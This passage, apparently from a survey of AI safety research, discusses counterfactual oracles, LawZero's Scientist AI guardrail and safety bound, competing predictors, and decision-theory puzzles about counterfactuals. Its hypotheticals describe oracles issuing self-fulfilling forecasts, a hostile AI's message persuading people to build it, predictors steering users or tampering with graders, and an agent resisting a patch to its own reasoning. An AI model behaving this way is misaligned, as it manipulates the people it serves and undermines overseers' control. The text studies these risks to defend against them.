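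o = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6o) + 0.01 × 6 = 4.218 + 0.594o

o = 4.218 / 0.406 ≈ 10.39

Each oracle therefore answers about 10.39 instead of 6, which is almost the self-consistent forecast. If both begin at 6, the average profit in their erasures is 7.78. Once they have learned that, the average rises to 8.84, then 9.47, and it keeps rising. More frequent erasures lower the answer only slowly, to 9.52 with a 10% chance of erasure and 7.29 with a 50% chance.

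This can happen even if neither oracle is designed to seek influence. Each correctly forecasts what would happen if people couldn't read its own answer, but they would usually still read an identical answer from the other oracle. A forecast of high profits may be harmless, but two oracles forecasting the bank run could settle near 10% or near 90%, depending on where they started.

Rubi and Johannes expect this to be common in practice. Users whose answer is hidden will probably ask again in different words. Two companies might also run separate oracles. In Rubi and Johannes's example, OpenAI and DeepMind both ask about semiconductor prices, and each oracle's forecast accounts for people seeing the other's. More oracles make the problem worse, because hiding one of many answers changes very little.

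One fix is to make all the oracles share a single random draw. In the company example, the two answers would then always disappear together, and both oracles would answer 6. A contest entry used a shared erasure for a pair of oracles, one of which predicted the other's score. Getting competing companies to share a draw would be harder, and any oracle outside the arrangement would still influence the rest. It also isn't clear what should count as an oracle. Rubi and Johannes note that people can produce self-fulfilling prophecies without technical help, as in asset bubbles.

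The other fix is for the programmers to promise not to ask again. Armstrong's sample question about Google's share price assumes that after an erasure they won't put the question to any oracle for a month. But the oracle's answer depends on what it predicts people will do, so the promise gives no protection if the oracle predicts they will break it.

### What people do when the answer is missing

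An erasure can change people's behaviour even if there is only one oracle. Suppose investors are waiting for the forecast for company 20 and take its absence as a bad sign, which reduces the profit from 6 to 5. The oracle will then answer 5, which is the correct profit if an expected forecast never arrives, but the company probably meant to ask what the profit would be if nobody expected a forecast. The hospital AI that reads scans has a similar problem if staff keep waiting for its reports.

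One contest entry avoids this by keeping the erasure secret for a while. The oracle chooses a message and a time to deliver it. If an erasure occurs, no message arrives, and people find out why only at the end of the episode. They then enter the message they wish they had received and the time they wanted it, and the oracle is scored on how closely its choices match theirs. Until the chosen time, people receive nothing whether or not an erasure has occurred, so they behave the same way in both cases. This suits an alarm, such as a warning that a research programme is about to produce something dangerous. It doesn't suit a forecast that everybody expects on Monday morning, because people would notice if it didn't arrive.

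Commenters also suggested that an oracle's owner insure against erasures. Cover would be cheap because erasures are rare, and the payout could compensate clients who don't get their answers. This would make it easier to keep a promise not to ask again, but the payout would also add another difference between the world with an erasure and the world without one.

Even if nobody reacts to the erasure, the answer describes a world in which nobody has read it. Armstrong acknowledges in the contest that the answer is "about another world, that we don't inhabit". That is sometimes what people need. For example, a town that asks about floods wants to know what will happen if nobody gets a warning. But if company 20 is planning its budget and intends to publish its forecast, it needs the figure of 7.8.

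The company can get this figure by asking two questions. The first answer is 6. The company commits to publishing 6 whatever happens next, and then asks what the profit will be. Only the new answer can be erased. The oracle answers 7.8. The commitment fixes the published number from outside, much as the Scientist AI does with its do operator. If the company kept going, each time replacing the number to be published with the latest answer, it would get 6, 7.8, 8.88 and 9.53, and eventually come close to 10.5. Repeated questioning therefore leads back to the self-consistent forecast, though people can stop at any step. A contest entry proposed the same kind of repeated questioning for a candidate preparing for a debate. The candidate's team asks how the debate will go, prepares using the answer, and then asks again.

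Rubi and Johannes consider other imaginary worlds the oracle could describe. If the oracle doesn't exist in that world, people there will want one and may build one. If no oracle can exist there, the world is very different from ours. People there might still produce useful research on AI alignment, but they wouldn't produce good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI. Nobody knows how to train the oracle to describe such a world either, because no random draw can create one.

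Their more practical suggestion is to imagine replacing the real oracle with a much simpler one that gives fixed answers. If the simple oracle always published 6 for company 20, the real oracle would answer 7.8. This keeps the imagined world close to the actual one, but somebody has to choose the fixed answers.

### Messages from the erasure world

The most ambitious questions for the oracle are about what people would write. In one contest entry, people promise that if an erasure occurs, they will watch events for a week and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle predicts that message at the start of the week. The message could contain lottery numbers, the locations of disasters or new scientific papers.

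The contestant also pointed out that a hostile AI could take over during the week after an erasure and write the message itself. The oracle would predict that message correctly, and people in the actual world, where the hostile AI doesn't yet exist, would read it. The message might persuade them to build that AI. This could happen even if the scoring worked as designed and the oracle had no hostile goal of its own.

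The risk depends on how the oracle chooses among possible messages. Another entry gives the example of drawing a hundred messages at random, ten of which come from hostile AIs. Somebody who reads one of the hundred has a 10% chance of reading a hostile message, which is also the chance that a hostile AI would have taken over during the period. An oracle that outputs the most likely message could be riskier. People would write thousands of different messages depending on what happened that week, but hostile AIs might all write nearly the same one. That message could then be the most likely even if a hostile AI arose only one time in a hundred.

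The risk also grows if people pass messages back from further ahead. At the end of the week, they might consult the oracle again before writing their message, and copy into it something from the week after. Suppose a hostile AI has a 0.1% chance of arising in any given month. A single message from one month ahead carries a risk of about 0.1%, but a chain of 120 monthly messages carries a risk of about 11%. The contestant at first concluded that people shouldn't use counterfactual oracles at all if they give long answers.

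Others in the discussion thought this too sweeping. One objection was that the hostile AI might not try. The erasure has already happened in its world, so it would have to give something up there to influence a world where the erasure never occurred. Theories of rational choice disagree about whether it should do that, so the objection only partly reassures the designers.

A better defence is to stop using all oracles for N days after each erasure, where N is how many days ahead the oracle predicts. Nobody in the erasure world then reads a message from further ahead, so the chain can't form. When no erasure occurs, people can use oracles as often as they like. The contestant accepted this as a big improvement. A hostile AI could still arise within the N days, which is a reason to keep N small.

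### Short answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose its answer from a list people believe to be safe. In the extreme case the list contains only "yes" and "no", and neither answer is likely to persuade anyone to release the oracle. People always read this oracle's answer, and its reward depends on what happens afterwards.

This limits what a message can contain, but it doesn't prevent self-fulfilling answers. Suppose people ask which of the 26 companies will make the most profit, and publicity adds 5 to the profit of whichever company the oracle names. Company 1 would otherwise win with 25. But if the oracle names company 5, its profit rises from 21 to 26, and the answer comes true. Any of the first five companies would be a correct answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which giving the answer doesn't change which answer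 is best.

Owners also can't always safely combine several short answers into a longer one. If a question has 1,024 possible answers, two oracles could each supply five of the ten binary digits needed to specify one. But unless people can check the first half before asking for the second, each oracle might supply half of a dangerous message.

A short list also limits what a hostile AI in an erasure world could write, so some contest entries combined the two designs. The options on the list still have to be chosen carefully. A commenter imagined asking a low-bandwidth oracle to choose among several plans, one of which would stop a hostile AI. If that AI would give the oracle the maximum reward after taking over, the oracle has a reason to recommend one of the other plans.

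### What training actually produces

So far the oracle has been an ideal reasoner that maximises the reward its designers wrote down. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, translates the design into ordinary machine learning. An erasure becomes a training episode. Somebody finds the correct answer without seeing the system's output, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to bring its output closer to that answer. Training continues for as long as the system is in use, and a random draw decides which episodes are used for training.

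*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, explains why the random selection matters. Developers usually train a system on one set of cases and then use it on others, which may differ in ways they haven't noticed. If the draw happens after the system has answered, and the system can't predict it, there can be no noticeable difference between the training cases and the rest. A system that behaves well in training must then behave well on the other cases too.

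That is a strong guarantee about typical behaviour, but it protects less well against rare, disastrous answers. If the chance of erasure is 1%, people will on average read 99 answers of a particular harmful kind before an erasure catches one. Armstrong and O'Rourke pessimistically assumed that a single answer might be enough to release the oracle.

In the comments on Dai's post, Alexander Turner questioned whether the grading is as safe as it sounds, since a physical machine computes the score and a sufficiently capable system might interfere with it. Dai thought the risk was much smaller if the machine only measured the distance between two stored answers. Christiano added that the usual training method, which makes small adjustments to reduce the error, doesn't favour interference. The open question was what kind of system the training would produce.

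Dai then considered different systems that training might produce. One tries to make its answer match the correct one, and another tries to get a good score from the grading machine. As long as neither can interfere with the machine, they behave identically, so training can't distinguish them. Even the first system might try to change the facts to fit its answer. The designers need a system that tries to be accurate while acting as though it had no influence on the outcome, even when it does. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and doubted whether training would produce it.

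Rubi and Johannes call the general problem underspecification, meaning that several systems fit the training data equally well. Suppose developers train an oracle on company records from a time when nobody published forecasts. One system learns to predict what the profit would be if nobody read its answer, while another learns to predict the profit that will actually follow its answer. Both get every record right, but once the company starts publishing their forecasts, the first answers 6 for company 20 and the second answers 10.5.

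Training with erasures can distinguish these two, because the answer of 10.5 is wrong in an erasure. This is an advantage over training on old records. But other differences remain hidden, such as whether the oracle cares only about the current question. An oracle that cares about its total score might distort an answer now to get easy questions later. One that wants to minimise its total error might prefer that people stop asking questions. An oracle might also try to make its earlier predictions come true, if it had the chance.

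Whether a system tries to influence future episodes can depend on the training algorithm. A commenter on Dai's post described an algorithm that leaves a system alone after a success and scrambles it completely after a failure. Over a long enough time, this would tend to leave a system that also acts to secure its success in future episodes, since any other kind would eventually be scrambled. The commenter later agreed that the argument doesn't apply to the usual method of small adjustments. Christiano said that most commonly used algorithms are known to optimise performance within each episode, at least roughly. That is reassuring about what the algorithm rewards, but a trained system could still have picked up longer-term aims that made no difference during training.

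Rubi and Johannes would prefer an oracle that doesn't know its answers have any effect, but they think it would be hard to build. A system could work out that it exists from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions". Even if such an oracle could be built, its ignorance might not prevent self-fulfilling prophecies. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes a hypothetical predictor that has no detailed model of itself and has noticed only that its own predictions always seem to come true. That belief alone could lead it to make such prophecies.

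One reader of *Underspecification of Oracle AI* asked why designers couldn't rely on oracles caring only about the current question, since that seemed the obvious result of training them one question at a time. The reply was that this outcome is more likely than not, but that nothing in the training favours it and nobody knows how to guarantee it or test for it. It also might not be enough, because an oracle that cares only about the current question could still give a slightly worse answer if it reasoned that its copies would do the same and that their answers would make its own question easier.

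## The Scientist AI: asking about worlds its answers do not affect

An oracle trained on erased answers could still end up with aims of its own. LawZero, a research organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio, hopes to build a question-answering system without any, called the Scientist AI. The central part of the system estimates how likely a statement is to be true, and its designers want it to have no preference about what people then do. The designers adopted the idea of cutting answers off from their effects from earlier oracle research. In 2025 they proposed asking about a world in which the answer has no influence, but in 2026 they switched to asking about the actual world, with the answer set by intervention.

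### Supposing that the answer has no effect

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes letting people ask how likely an event would be if the system's output were deleted at once, or if the system did not exist. No answer can be self-fulfilling in such a world. This resembles an erasure, except that nobody deletes anything and the system works out the answer from its model of the world. Its owners can therefore read every answer, and they don't need a machine to grade the answers. But they never see the imagined world, so they can't check an answer against what happens there.

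The calculation can also fail if the supposition contradicts the training data. The supposition then has probability zero, so conditioning on it is undefined and every answer fits the training objective equally well. For example, data full of news stories about the Scientist AI would contradict the supposition that it never existed. The paper treats this as a safety problem as well as a mathematical one, because a system with several equally acceptable answers could pick the one whose effects it prefers.

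A premise with a tiny probability is nearly as bad as one with zero probability. If the premise has a probability of one in a billion and the network's estimates can be off by one in a billion, the answer could be anything from 0 to 1, because the calculation divides by the premise's probability. The paper's remedy is to reject questions whose premises are impossible or nearly so. Random erasures avoid the problem because they really happen, perhaps one time in a hundred.

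Critics of the 2025 paper argued that a system reasoning as if it had no influence would be wrong about much more than its own effects. If the system doesn't exist in the imagined world, somebody else is using its electricity and chips, and its staff have other jobs. That slightly changes the economy and even the weather. This is a good objection to supposing that the system doesn't exist, but it has less force against supposing that somebody deletes one answer, since almost everything else stays the same.

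A narrower objection applies to both suppositions. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, notes that "assuming I never learn this answer" is false for anyone who has just read it. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes a different world from the reader's. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give the example of a navigation system that sends a crowd leaving a concert down the fastest road, which then becomes too congested to be the fastest. They also describe US school districts that give extra support to students who seem unlikely to graduate. But such a district, like the town that asks about floods, does want the answer that assumes nobody reads it, which is each student's chance of graduating without the support.

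### Setting the answer from outside

Heitzig's main example is a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. Heitzig's formula for their reaction gives these results:

| Announced chance of success | Real chance after the announcement |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.31 |
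| 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.93 |

If the oracle gives no answer, the chance is 0.40. An oracle that ignored its own influence would therefore output 0.40, and the chance would fall to 0.31 after people read that answer.

The 2026 design asks for the rows of this table. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe training questions that ask how likely an event would be if the system were to output q, for many different values of q. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* writes such a question with the do operator:

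Q(success | do(answer = q))

Here Q is the system's estimate. The system's answers are normally good evidence, so an announcement of 0.90 would suggest that the startup had strong prospects, just as the guard's inaction is evidence that the machine is sound. The operator removes this evidence by treating the announcement as set from outside, so only the announcement's effects can change the estimate.

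This removes the wrong-world problem, because the question is now about a world in which people read the answer. But the system has to know how people would react to announcements that nobody will make. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating these counterfactuals accurately an open problem. The later paper suggests setting up small artificial cases in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. It also assumes that every process governing a future event has already governed some past event. That is reasonable for the founder, since investors have long read forecasts, but less so for an oracle that almost everybody trusts, because nobody has observed how people react to one.

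Critics also doubted that a system could learn what causes what from records alone, without trying actions. One reply was that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes come before effects. The 2026 paper restricts its causal models to those that fit this assumption. This rules out many wrong models, but the system can still mistake an earlier event for a cause of the outcome when the two merely share a cause.

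### The Predictor and the code around it

The 2026 design separates the network that makes estimates, called the Predictor, from the code that decides what to release, called the Scaffold. The Predictor takes a statement and some context and returns a probability.

The Predictor's training data separate facts from claims. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. Everything else is recorded as something a particular person said. An article saying that the Earth is flat is therefore evidence about its author, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. The designers hope that it will learn to explain what people say instead of imitating them, since imitation could also teach it their goals. Training aims for the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from broad assumptions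 and updating on all the data.

Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold uses the Predictor as a guardrail. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a hypothetical user who asks whether a recipe would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the recipe a 55% chance of working. It then estimates a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to a harm on the designers' list. The Scaffold withholds the 55% estimate and returns the symbol "noprediction".

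The formal rule compares releasing the answer with refusing to give one:

increase in risk = logit Q(harm | do(release)) − logit Q(harm | do(no prediction))

The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of its odds. The Scaffold withholds the answer if the increase in the logit reaches a threshold α. If a refusal would leave a 1% chance of harm in the toxin case, the increase is −0.85 − (−4.60) = 3.75, and an α of 1 blocks the answer. But the same α would allow an answer that raised the chance of harm from 30% to 50%, which adds only 0.85. The rule depends on the proportional change in the odds, so the designers need a lower threshold where harm is already likely.

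The guardrail also has a baseline, refusing to answer, and it shares a problem with impact measures. The paper assumes that refusing leads to inaction and that inaction is the cautious option. But if hospital staff are waiting for a report on a scan, refusing may do more harm than giving an imperfect answer. The paper says such cases need a separate analysis.

### Training that ignores consequences

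The Predictor's training must not take consequences into account, although the guardrail does. LawZero explains why with the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also tries to predict the results. The player can make an accurate prediction by forecasting a defeat and then losing on purpose. To avoid rewarding similar behaviour, the designers require training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that the training objective, the updates to the network and the choice of which version to keep must not depend on the effects of releasing the Predictor's answers. This excludes reinforcement learning from real-world results and keeping whichever version turned out to be most accurate after release.

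Scoring a predictor for accuracy would not prevent it from steering events, as an example in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* shows. A point moves along a line, one step left or right at a time. The predictor publishes a forecast of the chance that the point will move right, and the actual chance equals any forecast between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is correct. The predictor could therefore steer the point to 5 by publishing 75% whenever the point is to the left of 5 and 25% whenever it is to the right.

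A consequence-invariant predictor could not do this. It must treat futures alike if its starting assumptions do not distinguish between them, and in this example left and right are mirror images, so any pull it exerts towards 5 must be matched by an equal pull towards −5. It could still steer the point to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The paper acknowledges this gap. It also requires symmetry only of the training process, not of every network produced along the way, because a half-trained network will make lopsided errors by accident.

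The rule covers a single training run. If people later observe the effects of released answers, those observations may enter the next run's data as ordinary records. One critic worried that a system could send itself messages by changing the world that supplies its future data. Training does not reward this, but it remains possible.

### The safety bound

Training could still produce a Predictor that steers people towards harm, even if nothing rewards it for doing so. The paper's main theorem limits the probability of this. It takes a harmful event chosen by the designers and calls a Predictor dangerous if its answers, released through the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a fixed amount compared with never answering. After t steps of training,

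ν_t(dangerous Predictors) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The left-hand side is the probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor. To define the right-hand side, the paper sorts all possible Predictors into bands by their distance from the training target. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply any band's dangerous share. After training, no band's dangerous share can exceed C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all the bands can't either. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C_bad is a billion, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out.

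The proof is short, so the safety case depends on those two numbers, and nobody can compute either directly. The paper argues that R_shell is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In its example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users for such harm to occur. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

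The paper offers this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. The illustration is optimistic, because a network uses the same weights for every question. A single mistaken belief, for example that slow psychological pressure is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors.

The argument for a small C_bad is that training receives no signal about consequences, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. This is plausible, but such accidents are hard to rule out. The paper proposes a partial test in which researchers search a narrow band for dangerous Predictors. They could refute the claim that these are rare by finding many, but could not prove it by finding none.

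The theorem also does not cover misuse of honest answers, hostile queries, deliberately corrupted data, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or agents built on top of the Predictor. It does not cover several Predictors that interact, which also undermines erasures. The designers still have to define harm. The paper says that a definition that withstands strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but it argues that the guardrail can work with an imperfect one.

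Finally, the guardrail has to keep even an ideal Predictor safe over a long series of answers. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of harm by 0.1, too little to trigger the guardrail, and these increases add up. Fifty answers would then raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to about 13%.

### Three correct answers for the founder

The Predictor can fill in the founder's table, but something still has to decide which number to announce. The 2026 paper asks for a self-consistent one:

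q = Q(success | do(answer = q))

In the founder's case, 0.10, 0.80 and 0.90 all qualify, but 0.80 is unstable. If the oracle announced 0.79 and kept replacing its answer with the result, its answers would fall to 0.10, while if it started at 0.81, they would rise to 0.90. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a prediction of this kind is easy to check, since it only has to match the results it brings about. All three answers pass this check, so it can't be used to choose between them, yet the founder is nine times as likely to succeed if the oracle announces 0.90 as if it announces 0.10.

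The 2026 design gives this choice to the Scaffold, which must follow explicit rules, such as preferring the answer with the lower risk of harm. If no number is self-consistent, the Scaffold can release the one that comes closest. This is better than leaving the choice to a trained network because people can audit the rules. But the Scaffold is still making a decision about the founder's future, and a rule based on estimates of harm is only as reliable as those estimates. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that doesn't depend on consequences, such as picking the answer that specifies the least about the future.

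Heitzig removes the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities. It is not enough to require that the real probability after announcing the set lie somewhere in it, because the set containing only 0.10, the set containing only 0.90 and the whole range from 0 to 1 all meet this requirement. Readers may also narrow the set down and act on part of it, so Heitzig requires it to contain exactly the probabilities that could result from any part of it, including an empty answer. The oracle reports the smallest such set. The Knaster–Tarski theorem in lattice theory guarantees that one exists, because enlarging a set can only add to the results that its parts could produce.

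The oracle can build the set in steps. If it gives no answer, the founder's chance is 0.40, so it adds 0.40 to the set. Announcing 0.40 would lower the chance to 0.31, so it adds 0.31 too. Readers could now act on 0.40, on 0.31 or on both together, which would lead to chances of 0.31, 0.23 and 0.27 respectively. The oracle adds the two new numbers, 0.23 and 0.27, and repeats the process.

In Heitzig's example, uncertainty unsettles the founder, and a wide range of answers pulls the result back towards 0.40. The final set contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, with some scattered points up to 0.40. It never reaches 0.80 or 0.90, because answers that start at 0.40 drift down. A second version starts with 0.40 and all three self-consistent answers, and produces the full range from 0.10 to 0.90.

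Heitzig's formula also gives the founder's real chance after each announcement. The figure for the low set follows from the formula but does not appear in the paper.

| What the oracle announces | Founder's real chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 |
| The low set | 0.22 |
| The range from 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.41 |

The first version nearly halves the founder's chances, even though the rule that produced it doesn't favor any outcome. The second leaves her chances almost the same as if the oracle had refused to answer, and gives her very little information. Heitzig regards the choice between the versions as a modelling decision. The designers make it in advance, so the oracle has no discretion to misuse.

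The answer can take a simpler form if higher announcements never lead to lower results and the reaction to a range always falls within the reactions to the numbers in it. The oracle then reports the interval from the no-answer baseline to the self-consistent number that repeated questioning would reach. For a founder who doesn't mind uncertainty, that interval is 0.10 to 0.40. For company 20 in the experiment with 26 fictional companies, it would be a profit of 6 to 10.5.

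A small error in the baseline can change the interval greatly. If the founder's chance without an answer were 0.79, the interval would run from 0.10 to 0.79, but at 0.81 it would run from 0.81 to 0.90. The baseline is itself a counterfactual, because it describes what people do when the oracle refuses to answer. Investors who take a missing forecast as a bad sign would therefore distort Heitzig's interval as well as an erasure oracle's answer.

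Heitzig leaves open how to estimate people's reactions to announcements the oracle never makes, since only the actual announcement has an outcome anyone can check. The Scaffold would also need changes, because it currently releases a single output. The approach might suit the guardrail better. If the guardrail's estimated probability of harm ranged from 1% to 30%, it could use the 30% figure or pass the decision to a person.

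### Making predictors compete

An alternative is to ask about the reader's actions instead of the oracle's announcements. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), a person lists the actions they might take, and a predictor predicts what would follow from each. A prediction affects the outcome through the person's reaction to it, so a prediction that takes the reaction as given can no longer fulfil itself.

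However, this creates a new incentive for the predictor to steer the person away from the better option when a worse one is easier to predict. Suppose option A succeeds half the time and option B a quarter of the time, and the predictor is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happens. If it is honest, the person chooses A, and the predictor's expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.69. If it claims that A succeeds only 20% of the time, the person chooses B, and the expected score rises to 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.56 because B's outcome is easier to predict.

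Hudson's solution uses two or more predictors and rewards each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. For each option, the person believes whichever prediction is most favourable. If there are two predictors and both give the false prediction about A, the person chooses B and each predictor gets a reward of 0. If one of them gives the true prediction about A instead, the person chooses A. The accurate predictor scores −0.69 and the other scores −0.92, so their rewards are 0.22 and −0.22.

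Exaggerating doesn't help a predictor either. If it claims that B succeeds 60% of the time, the person chooses B, but the predictor then scores worse than a rival that gave the true figure. It also gains nothing by steering the person towards a predictable option, because that raises both predictors' scores equally. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the person chooses the best option and the predictors are honest about it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones like this have that property.

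Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, using a training method that deliberately rewarded influence over the user's choice. A network trained without competition became more accurate about the actions the user chose but less accurate across all eight, and the user's results stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy and the user's results kept rising. Competition also reduced steering in a network that had already learned to influence the user's choice.

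Unlike erasures, this method doesn't sacrifice any answers, and its predictions are about a world in which people use them. But the list of actions has to be detailed. If a diner lists only restaurants, a predictor can still influence what they order. The list can be long, since repeatedly halving a list of a million actions leaves one after about 20 comparisons. The founder's investors also react to the forecast, and she can't choose their actions, so she would have to keep the forecast private or include their possible reactions in the options.

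The proofs also assume that all the predictors have the same information. In the simulation, two slightly different predictions from one network still produced honest behaviour, but that is weak evidence about systems with very different information. The incentive to be honest is weaker for options the person doesn't take, because nobody scores the predictions about them. The person can strengthen it by occasionally choosing at random among the options they find acceptable, which brings back a lottery. Predictions about options too dangerous to try even occasionally can't be checked this way, so the person has the least reason to trust them.

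## Must a theory of counterfactuals come first?

Proposals that involve shutdown buttons or erased answers require an agent to imagine a change in the world around it. But to choose between any actions at all, an agent must also work out what would happen if it took each of them, although it will take only one. Some researchers in agent foundations, the study of what agents are and how an ideal one would reason, believe that nobody understands this step well enough to build advanced AI safely. The step becomes difficult when the agent is part of the world it models and can examine its own program, because it may be able to work out what it is going to do.

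### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and whose only goal is to get as much money as possible. The agent is a program that has access to its own code and the rules of its small world. It spends a fixed time searching for proofs about what each choice leads to. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

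No such proof should exist, yet an agent with enough time to search always takes the $5. The proof it finds is of the following statement, P: "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0." The argument has six steps:

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent will eventually find it, and since 5 is more than 0, it will take the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
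3. It does not take the $10. In standard logic, an "if" statement whose condition is false counts as true whatever comes after it, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this much from its own code.
5. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, any system that can prove "if P has a proof, P is true" can also prove P.
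6. So P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, and P is true because the agent takes the $5, which it does because it has proved P. More time to think only makes the agent more likely to find the proof. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious counterfactual. It makes an action look bad, so the agent never takes the action and never finds out otherwise.

The agent's rule may seem unfair, because it favours the $5 whenever the agent finds a proof. A fairer agent would accept any proof about what its actions lead to, try short proofs first, and take whichever action the proof shows to be better. This agent takes the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But if its world is harder to calculate, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, and the agent may find that one first.

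An agent that uses probabilities has a related problem. If it is certain to take the $5, it cannot condition on taking the $10, because that event has probability zero. A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible but not sensible. Suppose the agent takes the $10 only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits, and that the damage costs $20 to repair:

E[money | takes the $5] = 5

E[money | takes the $10] = 10 − 20 = −10

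The agent takes the $5, and its records will always support that choice, because only damaged agents ever take the $10. Conditioning led to the same kind of mistake in the guard example, but here the agent conditions on its own choice.

Designers could make the agent try every action at random now and then. That often works, but an action can have different consequences when done habitually than when done occasionally at random. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. The interviewer might overlook a single random theft, so the agent could learn that stealing is worthwhile, but no one would hire a guard whose code made it steal routinely. Random trials are also dangerous. Demski later pointed out in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) that if there is a button that destroys the world, an agent that keeps trying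 everything will eventually press it.

### Copies and unwelcome patches

Intervention avoids the cosmic ray problem, because do(take the $10) leaves the circuits intact. One of Soares and Fallenstein's other objections to intervention is that a causal model needs a single variable for the agent's action, while a real action comes from many transistors. If some choices take more computation and overheat the machine, it isn't obvious how to cut the agent out of the model without losing that information.

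Their better-known objection concerns copies. Suppose two identical programs each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that reasons by intervention gives the other program some fixed probability p of cooperating:

Cooperate: 2 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p

Defect: 3 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1

Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, so both programs defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each if both had cooperated. The calculation relies on worlds in which one copy cooperates and the other defects, and no such world is possible.

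A case that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail bears more directly on safety. A researcher has a copy of a trading agent's original code and may plant a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will do this only if the code shows that the agent would pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent can install a patch that makes it refuse all such demands. It should, because a researcher who could see from the original code that the agent would install the patch would not plant the virus. But an agent that reasons by intervention treats the researcher's copy as a separate thing that it can't affect. It calculates that the patch would lose it $150 million instead of $100 million, so it might pay up to $49 million to avoid the patch. Such an agent resists an improvement to its own reasoning, and making it more intelligent would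 not change that.

Updateless decision theory, which Dai proposed in 2009, handles both cases. An agent that follows it chooses a complete policy and supposes that its program outputs that policy wherever anyone runs it. It cooperates with its copy and refuses the blackmailer. But the supposition is a logical counterfactual, and Soares and Fallenstein could not define it satisfactorily. One attempt considers outcomes from best to worst and looks for a proof that some policy leads to each one. Suppose the policies "high", "medium" and "low" have values of 3, 2 and 1, and the procedure must name the best policy for a program that always outputs "low". It can prove that the program never outputs "medium". It can then use the rule that led the other agent to take the $5, that anything follows from a contradiction, to prove that if the program output "medium", the value would be 3. It may therefore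 name "medium" as the best policy.

### How close is a solution?

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski called the problem "mostly settled", provided that some mathematics worked out. He argued that an agent's counterfactual expectations about an action should match its expectations conditional on taking that action, because otherwise it can be led into bets that are certain to lose. But an agent that always conditions fails a test called Troll Bridge. The agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying where it is. If it crosses because its logic is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. If the agent had a proof that crossing led to an explosion, only inconsistent logic could make it cross, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, so it never crosses,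 however sure it is that its logic is sound.

Demski proposed letting the agent learn its counterfactual expectations separately from its conditional ones. The two would have to agree in real situations, but not inside a hypothetical argument. A proof that crossing is bad would then not necessarily stop the agent, so the argument would fail and the proof would not exist. He acknowledged that he had not yet constructed such an agent. He also thought the approach might be useful in alignment. An agent never observes the results of actions it does not take, but people could tell it when its expectations about those results look badly wrong.

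Alexander Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that most agents never face the problem. Someone who doesn't know exactly which procedure their mind follows can suppose "my procedure recommends the $10" by imagining that they have a different procedure, which involves no contradiction. The supposition becomes impossible only for an agent that is certain which program it runs and holds that program fixed. Kocurek thinks this rarely applies to people but may apply to artificial agents with access to their own code. He considers the problem solvable even then, because philosophers have several workable accounts of reasoning from impossible premises, but he says they haven't settled which is best.

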